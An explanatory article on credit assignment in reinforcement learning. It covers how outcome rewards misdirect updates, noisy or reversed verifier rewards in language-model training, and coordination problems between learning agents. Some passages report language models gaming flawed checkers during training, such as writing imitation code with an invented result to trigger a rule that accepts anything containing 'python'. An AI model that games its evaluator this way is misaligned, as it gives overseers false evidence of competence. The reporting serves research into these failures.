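# When a trainer's reward punishes correct actions: ambiguous credit assignment in systems with several parts

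## How a single reward is divided among many causes

Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback on a whole result into changes to the parts that produced it. It belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a score and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The score comes from an evaluator, which may be a person, a test suite or another model. Often the evaluator gives a long piece of work a single score, called an outcome reward, based on a result such as a program passing its tests or a game ending in a loss. An outcome reward doesn't show which decision caused the result or which part of the system made that decision.

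When a system has one part that makes one decision, the whole reward applies to that decision. Credit becomes ambiguous in composite systems, whose behaviour comes from several components that can each be right or wrong. The components may be the agents in a team, the steps in one long attempt, or the beliefs and goals inside a single agent. When a composite system fails, the punishment usually applies to every component, including those that worked correctly. Sometimes this only adds noise, which averages out with more practice. Under other conditions, it trains a component to do the reverse of what the evaluator wanted.

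### What a reward does to a learner

Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, presents the field as a framework for taking decisions in sequence when consequences arrive late and information is limited. The learner in such a setting has a policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability in each situation. Training changes those probabilities. For policy-gradient methods, the family that made training on human feedback popular for language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the change down to one line. With the advantage as the score, it reads:

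Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

The symbol θ stands for the learner's adjustable numbers (in a neural network, its weights), and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The term with the triangle is a direction in which changing the weights makes action a more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better or worse the action did than the learner's current average. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger change when the advantage is larger in size.

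Suppose a chess program wins 60 per cent of its games, ignoring draws, and opens with the king's pawn half the time and the queen's pawn otherwise. A win scores 1 and a loss 0, so the advantage is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 for a win and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for a loss. If one weight controls the choice of opening through a logistic curve and the step size is 1, a single win with the king's pawn raises the probability of that opening from 50 per cent to about 55, while a single loss lowers it from 50 per cent to about 43.

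This calculation does not depend on whether the opening affected the result. If the program opened well and then threw away its queen on move thirty, the simplest version of the method gives the same −0.6 to the opening, the blunder and every sensible move in between. Lambert describes the same practice in language models. Some training methods, including those that compute the average from a group of answers to the same prompt, give every token (a word or a piece of one) the advantage of the whole response. Others train a second network to predict the final score from each point in the text. The advantage can then vary from token to token, but that network is another large model to train.

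Policy-gradient learning credits a reward to every action that came before it and relies on the errors to cancel out. To explain why such a crude method works, Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) describes a company that has earned 100,000 in a quarter and cannot tell whether its chief executive deserves a bonus. The company pays the executive a fraction of the money anyway. Some of these bonuses reinforce bad decisions, but if good decisions lead to good quarters more often than bad ones do, the bonuses favor good decisions over many quarters.

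Demski notes two drawbacks: the estimates are much noisier than they would be if the company knew who had done what, and the learner has to meet similar situations many times before the noise averages out. A more important limitation is that the bonus story assumes good actions precede good results more often than bad actions do. Whether this holds depends on the learner's surroundings, and the update rule can't ensure it. For a component of a larger system, those surroundings include the other components and their mistakes.

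### A game won or lost after many decisions

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the credit assignment problem in 1961 using games such as chess and checkers. Success in a game is clearly defined, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions", and Minsky asked how a learning machine should divide the credit for a win among them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still uses his phrase to define its subject. The trainer doesn't need to know how to play, only how to tell success from failure. A large part of the appeal of outcome rewards is that checking a result is often far easier than producing one, but a trainer who can only check the result may not know which moves deserve credit.

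The obvious way to divide a reward is equally, so that each decision in a game of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this could work where the decisions are independent enough of one another, but said the machines built that way were correspondingly weak at solving problems. A cautionary example is a program by Richard Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated random sequences of 64 instructions, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions in that sequence more likely to appear again in the same positions. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because Friedberg's scheme rewarded instructions one by one, while an instruction has merit only as part of a group that does something together.

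Allen Newell, whom Minsky quotes with approval, went further and doubted that "win, lose or draw" held enough information for any learning in a reasonable time. But a system can learn a great deal from one number at the end, given enough attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes how DeepSeek-R1 learned to produce long chains of mathematical reasoning from a reward for whether its final answer was correct. Its attempts at the problems of one 2025 mathematics competition averaged about 23,000 tokens each. A narrower form of Newell's worry remains, because a reward can be sufficient to improve the whole system and still be a poor guide to any particular part.

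### Which moment, and which part

Minsky's question covers both which moment caused the result and which part did. Agogino's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* uses the standard names for these two problems. Temporal credit assignment means working out what a particular action contributed to a full sequence of actions, and structural credit assignment means working out what a particular agent contributed to a common task. The parts can also lie inside one agent. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* applies "structural" to the component structures or internal decisions behind a single action. At the smallest scale, the parts are the individual weights of a neural network.

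For a single chess program, credit assignment is almost purely a temporal problem, because we know who played but not which move mattered. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives an example of the structural problem on its own, from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn side by side. Two agents gather resources on a grid that neither can see in full, and every resource collected adds 1 to a reward they share. Agent A spots a resource and mistakenly walks away from it, at the same moment that agent B picks up a resource somewhere else. Although the reward arrives without delay, the update strengthens A's mistake because A also receives the reward that B earned.

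Maisonhaute and colleagues also describe a further confusion that arises when several agents learn together. Each agent's results depend on what its teammates do, and the teammates are changing too. When an agent's reward goes up, the cause may be its own new behaviour or a teammate's.

In current language-model systems, the two questions usually arise together. A model that searches the web, runs code and passes messages to other models produces a long trajectory (one complete attempt at a task, from first action to final result). Zhang lists possible causes of the outcome, ranging from single tokens through tool calls and memory operations to entire agents. If one wrong tool call on the third turn makes the attempt fail, dozens of correct later actions can be penalized along with it.

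Demski's general definition covers all these cases. Someone is doing a task, using a strategy made of interacting pieces, which may be rules, people or a neural network. They get some feedback about how well the task is going and want to use it to adjust the strategy. Credit assignment is the step from the feedback to the adjustment. By this definition, elections, courts and payrolls all have a credit assignment problem.

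Credit is hard to divide mainly because the causes interact. In the 1970s John Holland began work on learning systems made of many small rules that paid one another in a virtual currency. A rule that produced a good output received currency and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Demski recalls that some rules accumulated currency by activating useful rules while adding nothing themselves. The scheme rewarded these parasites as much as the rules that helped cause the good output.

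Companies often do better than that because, according to Demski, they have a model of themselves. When profits fall, a firm can separate weak sales from high production costs, trace poor sales to poor quality, and sometimes attribute the fall to the economy and punish nobody. An evaluator who has only the profit figure cannot make these distinctions. The evaluator also cannot see what profit the firm would have made if one department had acted differently, and fair blame would require that comparison, which is called counterfactual credit.

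### The navigator and the driver

In a small example of this difficulty, a van stands at a fork where only one branch leads to the depot. A navigator says left or right, and a driver either follows the instruction or does the opposite. The navigator's job is to name the road to the depot, and the driver's job is to take the road the navigator names. The trainer waits at the depot, out of earshot, and sees only whether the van arrives. The trainer rewards both of them if it does and punishes both if it does not.

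| Navigator's call | Driver | Van | What the navigator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows | Arrives | Reward for a correct call |
| Correct | Does the opposite | Fails to arrive | Punishment for a correct call |
| Wrong | Follows | Fails to arrive | Punishment for a wrong call |
| Wrong | Does the opposite | Arrives | Reward for a wrong call |

The navigator and the driver reach the destination if they are both right or both wrong. If they fail, exactly one of them was wrong, and the trainer can't tell which. In the second row, the navigator made the correct call, but the update makes that call less likely next time. In the third row, the driver faithfully carried out a bad instruction, and the update makes the driver less likely to do so again. In the fourth row, the two errors cancel, so the trainer rewards both the navigator and the driver.

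Whether the navigator learns to make correct calls through practice depends on the driver. If the driver nearly always follows the calls, correct ones bring the van home far more often than wrong ones, and the stray punishments cancel out as Demski describes. If the driver habitually does the opposite, wrong calls succeed more often, and the navigator's calls get worse with practice. The two cases differ in the sign of Youden's index, which is the chance of reward after a correct call minus the chance after a wrong one. The trainer might not notice the problem, because a navigator who has learned to name the wrong road and a driver who always does the opposite will bring the van home every time.

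### Three ways for feedback to mislead

Unlike the trainer at the depot, some trainers misobserve what happened. The resulting mistakes are easy to confuse with the van's, because in every case the trainer punishes a correct action. There are three possibilities, each needing a different fix.

The evaluator may misread the result. For example, the van arrives, but the trainer is watching the wrong gate and records a failure. In software, a broken test rejects a program that works. Better observation of the outcome, through a second gatekeeper or a repaired test, fixes this.

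The evaluator may read the result correctly and still be unable to tell which part caused it. In the table, nobody disputes whether the van came in, so a second gatekeeper would not help. The trainer needs to know what happened inside the van. A recording of the navigator's words and a map of the fork would show which part caused the result in every row.

The learner may also take the feedback to mean something the evaluator did not intend. Suppose the trainer sits in the back seat of a car and can see everything that happens. The navigator makes a correct call, the driver ignores it, and the trainer says "good" to the navigator. The driver hears this and takes it as approval for ignoring the call, even though the trainer knew who deserved the credit. A policy-gradient learner does not interpret feedback, but its update can misassign credit in a similar way. When a reader marks an answer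 down for its last sentence, the update lowers the probability of every sentence in the answer.

All three differ from the more familiar problem of a badly chosen goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A trainer who thinks the motorway is always quickest might reward the crew for time spent on it. The crew could then circle the motorway all day and correctly receive the reward for doing so, and the trainer would need to reward something else. The trainer at the depot already rewards arrival, which is exactly what the trainer wants, so there is no better goal to switch to.

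In practice, trying to solve one of these problems can still cause the other. An evaluator who doesn't know whom to reward may start rewarding steps that look sensible, such as joining the motorway. This reduces the ambiguity if the steps really do lead to the depot, but if they only appear to, the evaluator has replaced the credit problem with a badly chosen goal.

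## Occasional mistakes and systematic reversal

The van's trainer never misreports an outcome, yet it sometimes punishes a navigator who named the right road. This is a mistaken punishment, in which a correct action receives negative feedback. Reward reversal occurs when a component gets more reward, on average, for being wrong than for being right. Mistaken punishments and reward reversal can each occur without the other, so reversal is not simply the result of many mistaken punishments.

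Suppose an evaluator punishes 80 per cent of a component's correct actions and all of its wrong ones. The component still improves, because only correct actions are ever rewarded. Now suppose the evaluator punishes only 10 per cent of correct actions, but 5 per cent of wrong ones. Training then makes the component worse, because wrong actions are rewarded more often than correct ones.

### The expected update

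A short derivation shows why. Take a component with two options, one right and one wrong. It picks the right one with probability c, and a single weight z sets c through the same logistic curve as in the chess example. The reward is r, the learner's current average reward is b, and the step size is 1. The update rule then changes z as follows:

- after a right action, which happens with probability c, z changes by (r − b)(1 − c);
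- after a wrong action, which happens with probability 1 − c, z changes by −(r − b)c.

Weighting each change by how often it happens gives the average change:

E[Δz] = c(1 − c) · (E[r | right] − E[r | wrong])

The average b drops out, because it appears in both terms and cancels. The factor c(1 − c) is never negative, so it affects the speed of learning and never the direction. The direction depends only on the bracket. When a reward is either 1 or 0, the bracket is Youden's index:

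J = P(reward | right) − P(reward | wrong)

The formula does not depend on why a correct action went unrewarded. A broken test that rejects good work and a driver who ignores a good instruction have the same average effect on a component's weight if they produce the same two chances of reward. Experiments with faulty tests are therefore useful evidence about the van example, even though it involves no faulty test.

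### A driver with fixed habits

Suppose the driver follows each instruction with probability d and does the opposite otherwise. Assume also that d is fixed, though it would change if the driver were learning too. The van gets home with probability d after a correct instruction and 1 − d after a wrong one, since a wrong instruction succeeds only when the driver disobeys it. The difference between these probabilities is J = d − (1 − d) = 2d − 1.

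| Driver follows (d) | Correct calls punished | J | A navigator who starts at 50 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | +1.0 | reaches 90 per cent correct in about 13 trips |
| 0.8 | 20% | +0.6 | reaches 90 per cent correct in about 22 trips |
| 0.55 | 45% | +0.1 | reaches 90 per cent correct in about 133 trips |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | shows no average change |
| 0.3 | 70% | −0.4 | falls to 10 per cent correct in about 33 trips |

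The trip counts are based on the average update and leave out random variation. At d = 0.8 the trainer punishes the correct navigator one time in five, but the navigator still learns to name the right turn, at 60 per cent of the speed it would with a perfectly obedient driver. At d = 0.3 the navigator learns to name the wrong turn. In both cases the trainer reports every outcome accurately.

The trainer would also see progress in both cases. With the disobedient driver, the van arrives on half its trips at the start and on 70 per cent once the navigator has learned to call every fork wrong. This may be fine for a trainer who cares only about arrivals, but it becomes a problem when someone replaces the driver or wants to use the navigator's calls for anything else.

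### Training a language model on flipped test results

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the same relationship for language models. They studied GRPO, the widely used training method in which a model makes several attempts at one problem and the update compares each attempt with the group's average. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their equation for the simplest case is:

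dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. One factor of p(1 − p) is the c(1 − c) from the derivation above, and the other converts a change in the weight into a change in probability. J is the only factor that can be negative. When J is positive, wrong answers die out; when it is zero, nothing pushes the model either way; and when it is negative, wrong answers replace right ones. The exception is a model that never produces a right answer, which stays where it is because it has no right answers to reinforce.

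Rad and colleagues summarize the case of positive J as "rate, not fate": errors in the reward slow learning but don't change where it ends. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. They also looked at a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model. When J is negative, the penalty stops the decline, but the model still ends up worse than it started.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. The model made eight attempts at each of 10,239 training problems. Tests determined which programs worked, and the researchers then flipped some of these verdicts at random, with one probability for working programs and another for broken ones. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of 594 problems on its first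 attempt.

| Chance of reward for a working program | Chance of reward for a broken program | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The third and last rows give the clearest evidence that reversal differs from frequent mistaken punishment. In the third, the model received no reward for 70 per cent of its working programs and still got better at writing them. In the last, it received no reward for only half of its working programs, but broken programs were rewarded slightly more often than working ones, and the model lost nearly all of its ability to write working programs.

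The collapse in the last row is surprisingly steep for such a small negative J. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. As the model got worse, it may have written longer answers that exceeded the length limit, which the training software scored as zero regardless of their content. That would have pushed J down further during the run. Rad and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs were too short to confirm that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy.

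False negatives, which withhold reward from right answers, and false positives, which reward wrong ones, count equally in J. Yet of the two runs at J = 0.3, the one with only false positives ended 1.4 points below the one with only false negatives. At the starting accuracy of 12.8 per cent, and treating all problems as equally hard, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives, so the equation predicts that the first run initially learns more than twice as fast. When most attempts fail, false positives reward so many broken programs that they dilute the rewards for working ones. The equation predicts the opposite advantage in the long run, when the last wrong answers should disappear faster without false negatives, but the model was far from that stage.

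False positives also do more harm than false negatives at lower error rates. In retraining runs reported in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 10 per cent false-negative rate lowered a model's average score across six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, while a 10 per cent false-positive rate lowered it to 46.8.

An earlier robotics study also found the threshold at J = 0. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) simulated a teacher who marked each of a robot's actions correct or wrong while it sorted objects or crossed a maze. The robot learned both tasks when fewer than half of the marks were mistaken and failed when half or more were, and J reaches zero at half.

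### Errors in groups and errors that repeat

Random flips are a mild test. Real evaluators make mistakes in clumps, and they make the same mistakes again and again.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied errors that occur in clumps. They trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and, with probability p, inverted every test result for a group of attempts at one problem. This multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2p, which equals the van's 2d − 1 if p is the chance of disobedience. Late in training, the average score stayed within one point of the clean run's 89 per cent with up to 20 per cent of groups inverted, and within about two points at 30 per cent. The best scores fell by 8 points at 40 per cent inversion and by 30 points at 50 per cent. Because there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the confidence intervals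 include larger losses at the low noise rates.

At 50 per cent inversion J is zero, so the model should have learned nothing, but its best score was still about 60 per cent, up from 49 per cent before training. This is probably because the researchers did not invert the part of the reward that penalised answers without a properly marked block of code. The model could still learn to format its answers correctly, which gave them a chance of passing.

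Plesner and colleagues also ran a grid of 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, and warn readers not to take differences between its cells at face value. The best score was 0.896 with 50 per cent false negatives and 5 per cent false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. The design can't show that false positives do greater harm. One random draw decided whether all the passes in a group became failures, and another decided whether all the failures became passes. If only one of these happened, every attempt in the group had the same score and GRPO had nothing to compare. If both happened, the ranking was reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chance of either case, and nearly every cell rests on a single run, so the gap between the two scores is probably luck.

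The damage depends on more than J. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 when they flipped the rewards of 10 per cent of attempts individually, and 0.891 when they inverted the rewards of 10 per cent of whole groups, although J was 0.8 in both cases. Inverting a whole group reverses its ranking but keeps it consistent, while individual flips scramble the ranking within a group.

The share of flipped rewards at which training fails also differs between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark with rewards flipped on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent flips, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

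In all of these experiments, the researchers drew fresh errors as training went on. A weak test suite repeats its errors, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect of such persistent errors, fixing the main hypotheses and the margin for judging them before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests (about three per task) and the other for passing a different set (about a hundred per task). Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and scored every model on new tasks with the larger test sets.

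The model trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks it finished 0.20 points behind, and the upper confidence bound on that gap, 0.75 points, was within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test sets and judged about 48 per cent of them wrong. Many of the others failed because of defects in the larger test sets.

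The errors persisted, but the models did not get measurably worse. A positive J explains part of this, since even weak tests reject many wrong programs while passing most correct ones. Zhang also found the same wrong outputs in samples from the models before any training, which suggests that the weak tests failed to remove old errors rather than teaching new ones. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow over 400 updates, nor over 800 in a follow-up with two other model families, although the follow-up could have missed a modest rise in one of them. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, however, wrong answers should die out, and the false-positive share fell in only one of the three families over the original 400 updates. These were small models writing short programs, so the results give limited reassurance about larger models or longer programs.

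Some real evaluators come close to J = 0. J is the share of wrong answers an evaluator catches minus the share of right answers it rejects, so it can't be larger than the first share. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public code tests caught 82 to 91 per cent of wrong programs and constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35 to 56 per cent. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9 to 13 per cent. Its J was therefore at most 0.13, and would have been negative if it had also rejected more than about an eighth of the right answers. It rejected few of them, so its J was positive but small.

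### Mistakes that cost nothing, or help

The harm from a reward error also depends on which answer it affects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. Its proofs cover a simplified learner with one prompt and exact updates. The idea behind them is that training pushes an answer up or down by roughly the answer's probability multiplied by its advantage.

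Two kinds of reward error are mostly harmless. The first is an error that leaves an answer's reward below the learner's starting average reward. Such an answer usually won't gain probability, so it matters little whether the evaluator marked it slightly too low or too high, unless it is the best answer, which the learner needs to gain probability. The second is an error on an answer the learner hardly ever produces, which has almost no effect over a limited stretch of training.

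A mistaken reward can speed up learning when it underrates a mediocre answer. Suppose a question has a bad answer worth 0, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and an excellent one worth 1. The learner gives them with probabilities of 69, 30 and 1 per cent, for an average reward of 0.16. With accurate rewards, the push on the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 0.34 ≈ 0.10, and the push on the excellent one is 0.01 × 0.84 ≈ 0.008. The learner therefore moves quickly towards the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can then stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If the evaluator wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0, the average falls to 0.01, the push on the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative, and the push on the excellent one rises to about 0.01.

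A trainer can't rely on luck to produce errors of this kind. But the example shows that counting mistakes is a poor way to judge feedback, even when J is positive.

### Why mistakes should average out, and when they don't

The optimistic view of ambiguous credit is the one behind the chief executive's bonus. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski describes the misdirected updates as "just noise which should eventually cancel out". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

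1. In each situation, a right action earns a reward more often than a wrong one.
2. The learner meets each situation, or others that it treats in the same way, many times.
3. The first premise stays true while the learner changes.

If all three premises hold, the helpful updates outweigh the harmful ones and the learner improves. The argument is valid, and the experiments with random flips mostly support it. But each premise can fail, even when the trainer is honest and observant.

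The first premise survives any mistake that falls equally on right and wrong actions. If a puncture stops the van on one trip in ten, whatever anyone does, both chances of reward shrink by a tenth and J drops from 0.6 to 0.54. Trouble starts when mistakes are more likely after a right action. Suppose that the correct road is usually an unpaved track, and the driver distrusts tracks. The driver follows 30 per cent of correct calls and 60 per cent of wrong ones. A correct call then earns a reward 30 per cent of the time and a wrong call 40 per cent, so J is −0.1. If the navigator starts out correct on only one call in ten, the driver obeys 57 per cent of calls overall. A trainer who knew only this figure would put d = 0.57 into the formula, get J = +0.14 and expect the navigator to improve. (In some cases, no amount of outcome data can settle the sign.)

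J can also be positive overall when the reward is reversed for some kinds of case. Suppose that the driver follows 90 per cent of calls in town and 30 per cent in the country, and that four trips in five are in town. Across all trips J is +0.56, but at country forks it is −0.4. A navigator who treats the two kinds of fork separately will become excellent in town and consistently wrong in the country. Zhang's data are also uneven, in a way that no single index for the whole test suite would show. On tasks where a quick check before training had found the tests to be weak, 46 per cent of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2 per cent on the other tasks.

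The second premise is about the number of trips. If a navigator starts with a 50 per cent chance of making the correct call, each trip raises that chance with probability d and otherwise lowers it. With d = 0.8, there is a 6 per cent chance that most of the first five trips lower it. With d = 0.55, the chance is 41 per cent, and even after 101 trips it is still about 16 per cent. If the navigator visits a thousand different forks once each and nothing learned at one carries over to another, then at d = 0.8 the training will make the correct call less likely at about 200 forks, with no second visit to correct the error.

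Demski raises this point as a doubt about the whole approach. The averaging needs ergodicity, which here means that the learner keeps returning to the same situations. Chess meets this condition because each new game starts from the same position. Demski grants that real life may be ergodic in principle, but thinks the universe would reach heat death before situations repeated. That is too pessimistic for a system that generalizes well, because such a system can learn the same lesson from two different forks. But generalization brings back the problem of the town and the country, because grouping situations together helps only if J has the same sign in all of them.

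The third premise fails when training changes the mistakes. Rad and colleagues allow for this in their theory, but they held the injected error rates fixed in their experiments. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, let the rates change during training. They trained models on sums of long decimals and made the evaluator err in specific ways. In one version, it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. The models learned to give close answers, and by about the fiftieth update the evaluator was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so learning stalled. In another version, the evaluator rejected correct answers written in a certain format. The models stopped using the format and kept improving, so these mistaken punishments only delayed learning.

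The most damaging blind spot was a rule that accepted any answer containing the word "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, the model trained with this rule solved 0.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 85.6 per cent after clean training. It had learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. The same rule with the word "Certainly" was much less harmful. The model began its answers with "Certainly!", but its arithmetic was mostly correct, and its accuracy levelled off at 64 per cent.

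A model can collapse even if the false-positive rate starts out very low. For example, suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are imitation code, which is always wrong. The other 99 per cent use ordinary working and are right 40 per cent of the time. The evaluator rewards every right answer and every piece of imitation code. It accepts fewer than 2 per cent of all wrong answers, so J for right and wrong answers is about 0.98, which looks close to perfect.

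But the updates also change how often the model chooses each style. The evaluator rewards imitation code every time and ordinary working 40 per cent of the time, so J for the choice between styles is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Unless its ordinary working improves quickly enough, the model chooses imitation code more and more often, and its accuracy falls towards zero. Throughout the decline, the evaluator still rewards right answers more often than wrong ones.

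## Rewards that depend on a partner's mistakes

So far the van's driver has followed instructions with a fixed probability. Now suppose the driver learns too, from the same reward as the navigator.

### Two learners in one van

Let n be the chance that the navigator names the right road and d the chance that the driver follows the instruction. The van gets home if both are right or both are wrong:

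P(arrival) = nd + (1 − n)(1 − d)

The navigator's Youden index is still 2d − 1. By the same reasoning, the driver's is 2n − 1, because obeying is the better choice only if the navigator is usually right. Each learns to act correctly only while the other acts correctly more than half the time.

If the navigator and driver learn at the same speed, the starting value of n + d determines what they learn. If it is above 1, the navigator learns to name the right road and the driver learns to obey. If it is below 1, the navigator learns to name the wrong road and the driver learns to disobey. When n + d = 1, the two average updates are equal and opposite, so a pair that starts on this line stays on it, and a pair that starts on either side never crosses it. The table shows two pairs trained with average updates and the same step size of 1 as before.

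| Trips | Pair 1: right calls | Pair 1: driver obeys | Pair 1: arrivals | Pair 2: right calls | Pair 2: driver obeys | Pair 2: arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 54% | 80% | 30% | 38% |
| 10 | 19% | 17% | 70% | 76% | 60% | 55% |
| 20 | 9% | 9% | 84% | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| 30 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 93% | 92% | 86% |

Pair 1 starts at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and ends up with both members wrong. Pair 2 starts at 1.1 and ends up with both members right, but its navigator's accuracy first slips from 80 per cent to about 75 by the seventh trip because the driver disobeys most of the early calls. Meanwhile, the driver is learning to obey because the navigator is usually right. Once the driver obeys more than half the time, the navigator's index turns positive, and the navigator's accuracy is back above 80 per cent by about the fifteenth trip.

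Pair 1 has more arrivals than pair 2 in every row, so a trainer who had to choose which crew to keep from the arrival figures alone would keep the wrong one.

The trainer would discover the problem when replacing the driver. If an obedient driver takes over pair 1's van after 30 trips, arrivals drop from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. The navigator can relearn, because the index is now +1, but needs about 37 trips to reach 90 per cent correct, compared with 13 for a navigator starting at 50 per cent. Relearning takes longer the longer the old crew practised together, because a navigator who almost never names the right road has few chances to be rewarded for it.

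The n + d rule depends on the navigator and driver learning at the same speed. If Pair 2's driver learns less than about a third as fast as its navigator, the navigator's accuracy falls below 50 per cent before the driver has learned to obey, and Pair 2 also ends up doubly wrong. A driver with fixed habits is the extreme case, because it doesn't learn at all.

Reversal also depends on how the parts combine. It can happen in the van because two errors cancel. If any single error ruined the trip, the chance of arrival would be nd and the navigator's index would be d, which is never negative. A bad partner would then slow the navigator's learning without reversing it. When errors cancel, a longer chain usually brings the index closer to zero. If ten people relay a yes-or-no message and each passes it on correctly 80 per cent of the time, the index for any one of them is 0.6⁹, or about 0.01.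 If one of the other nine instead usually flips the message, the index is negative.

### The climbing game

A good action that is penalized when the partner gets its half wrong can look bad even without errors that cancel. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game with this property, which researchers still use as a test. Two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table.

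| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best pair of choices is A and A. But at the start each agent is exploring, and sees only the average of what its choices earn against a partner who plays more or less at random. For the row agent, these averages are:

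- A: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3
- B: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.7
- C: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = +1.7

The column agent's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and +3.7 for A, B and C. Both agents learn to play C, and the row agent ranks A last, although A is its half of the best pair. If the column agent splits its other plays equally between B and C, A becomes the row agent's best choice only when the column agent plays A more than about 61 per cent of the time. The equivalent threshold for the column agent is about 65 per cent, so neither agent has a reason to switch to A before the other does.

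Claus and Boutilier ran the game with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Both agents began by playing C, for a payoff of 5. The row agent then found that B earned 6 against a partner playing C, and switched. The column agent also switched to B, which raised the payoff to 7. They stayed there because if either agent tried A alone, both would lose 30.

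They also tested learners that could see their partner's choices and estimated the reward for each pair of choices separately. Such a learner can discover that A and A gives a reward of 11. In their experiments, knowing exactly who did what gave it little advantage over a learner that ignored its partner, because it still chose by averaging over what it expected the partner to do.

Exploration does more damage in larger teams. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that if each of m agents tries a random action with probability ε, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. With ten agents exploring 5 per cent of the time, at least one acts randomly in about 40 per cent of rounds, which affects every agent's reward.

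### Forgiving a partner's early mistakes

Most of the penalties in the climbing game come from a partner who is still learning. An agent could therefore ignore bad results early on and start counting them later. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The agent always counts a result that is at least as good as its current estimate for the action. It counts a worse result only with probability

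0.01 + 2.5^(−2T)

where T is a "temperature" that starts at 500 for each action and shrinks by half a per cent each time the agent uses that action. At first the agent disregards about 99 per cent of disappointing results. With these settings, it has to use an action about 1,430 times before it counts half of them.

In the climbing game, the lenient learners ended on the best pair in an average of 99.24 per cent of runs, and on B and B in the rest. Panait and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the reward for B and B is 14 or 0 with equal chance. A lenient learner at first values B at 14 because it ignores the zeros. As it starts to count them, its estimate drops and it tries A again. The lenient learners still found the best pair in 93.52 per cent of runs, compared with about 40 per cent for an earlier optimistic method.

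The same idea works with newer learning methods. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an optimistic policy-gradient method reached the best pair of actions in the climbing game, while the same method without optimism settled on a pair with a lower reward. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents on a grid get the highest reward by meeting at one location, but lose 10 if either ends up one step away. Ordinary learners often choose a safer meeting place, while optimistic learners mostly choose the best one.

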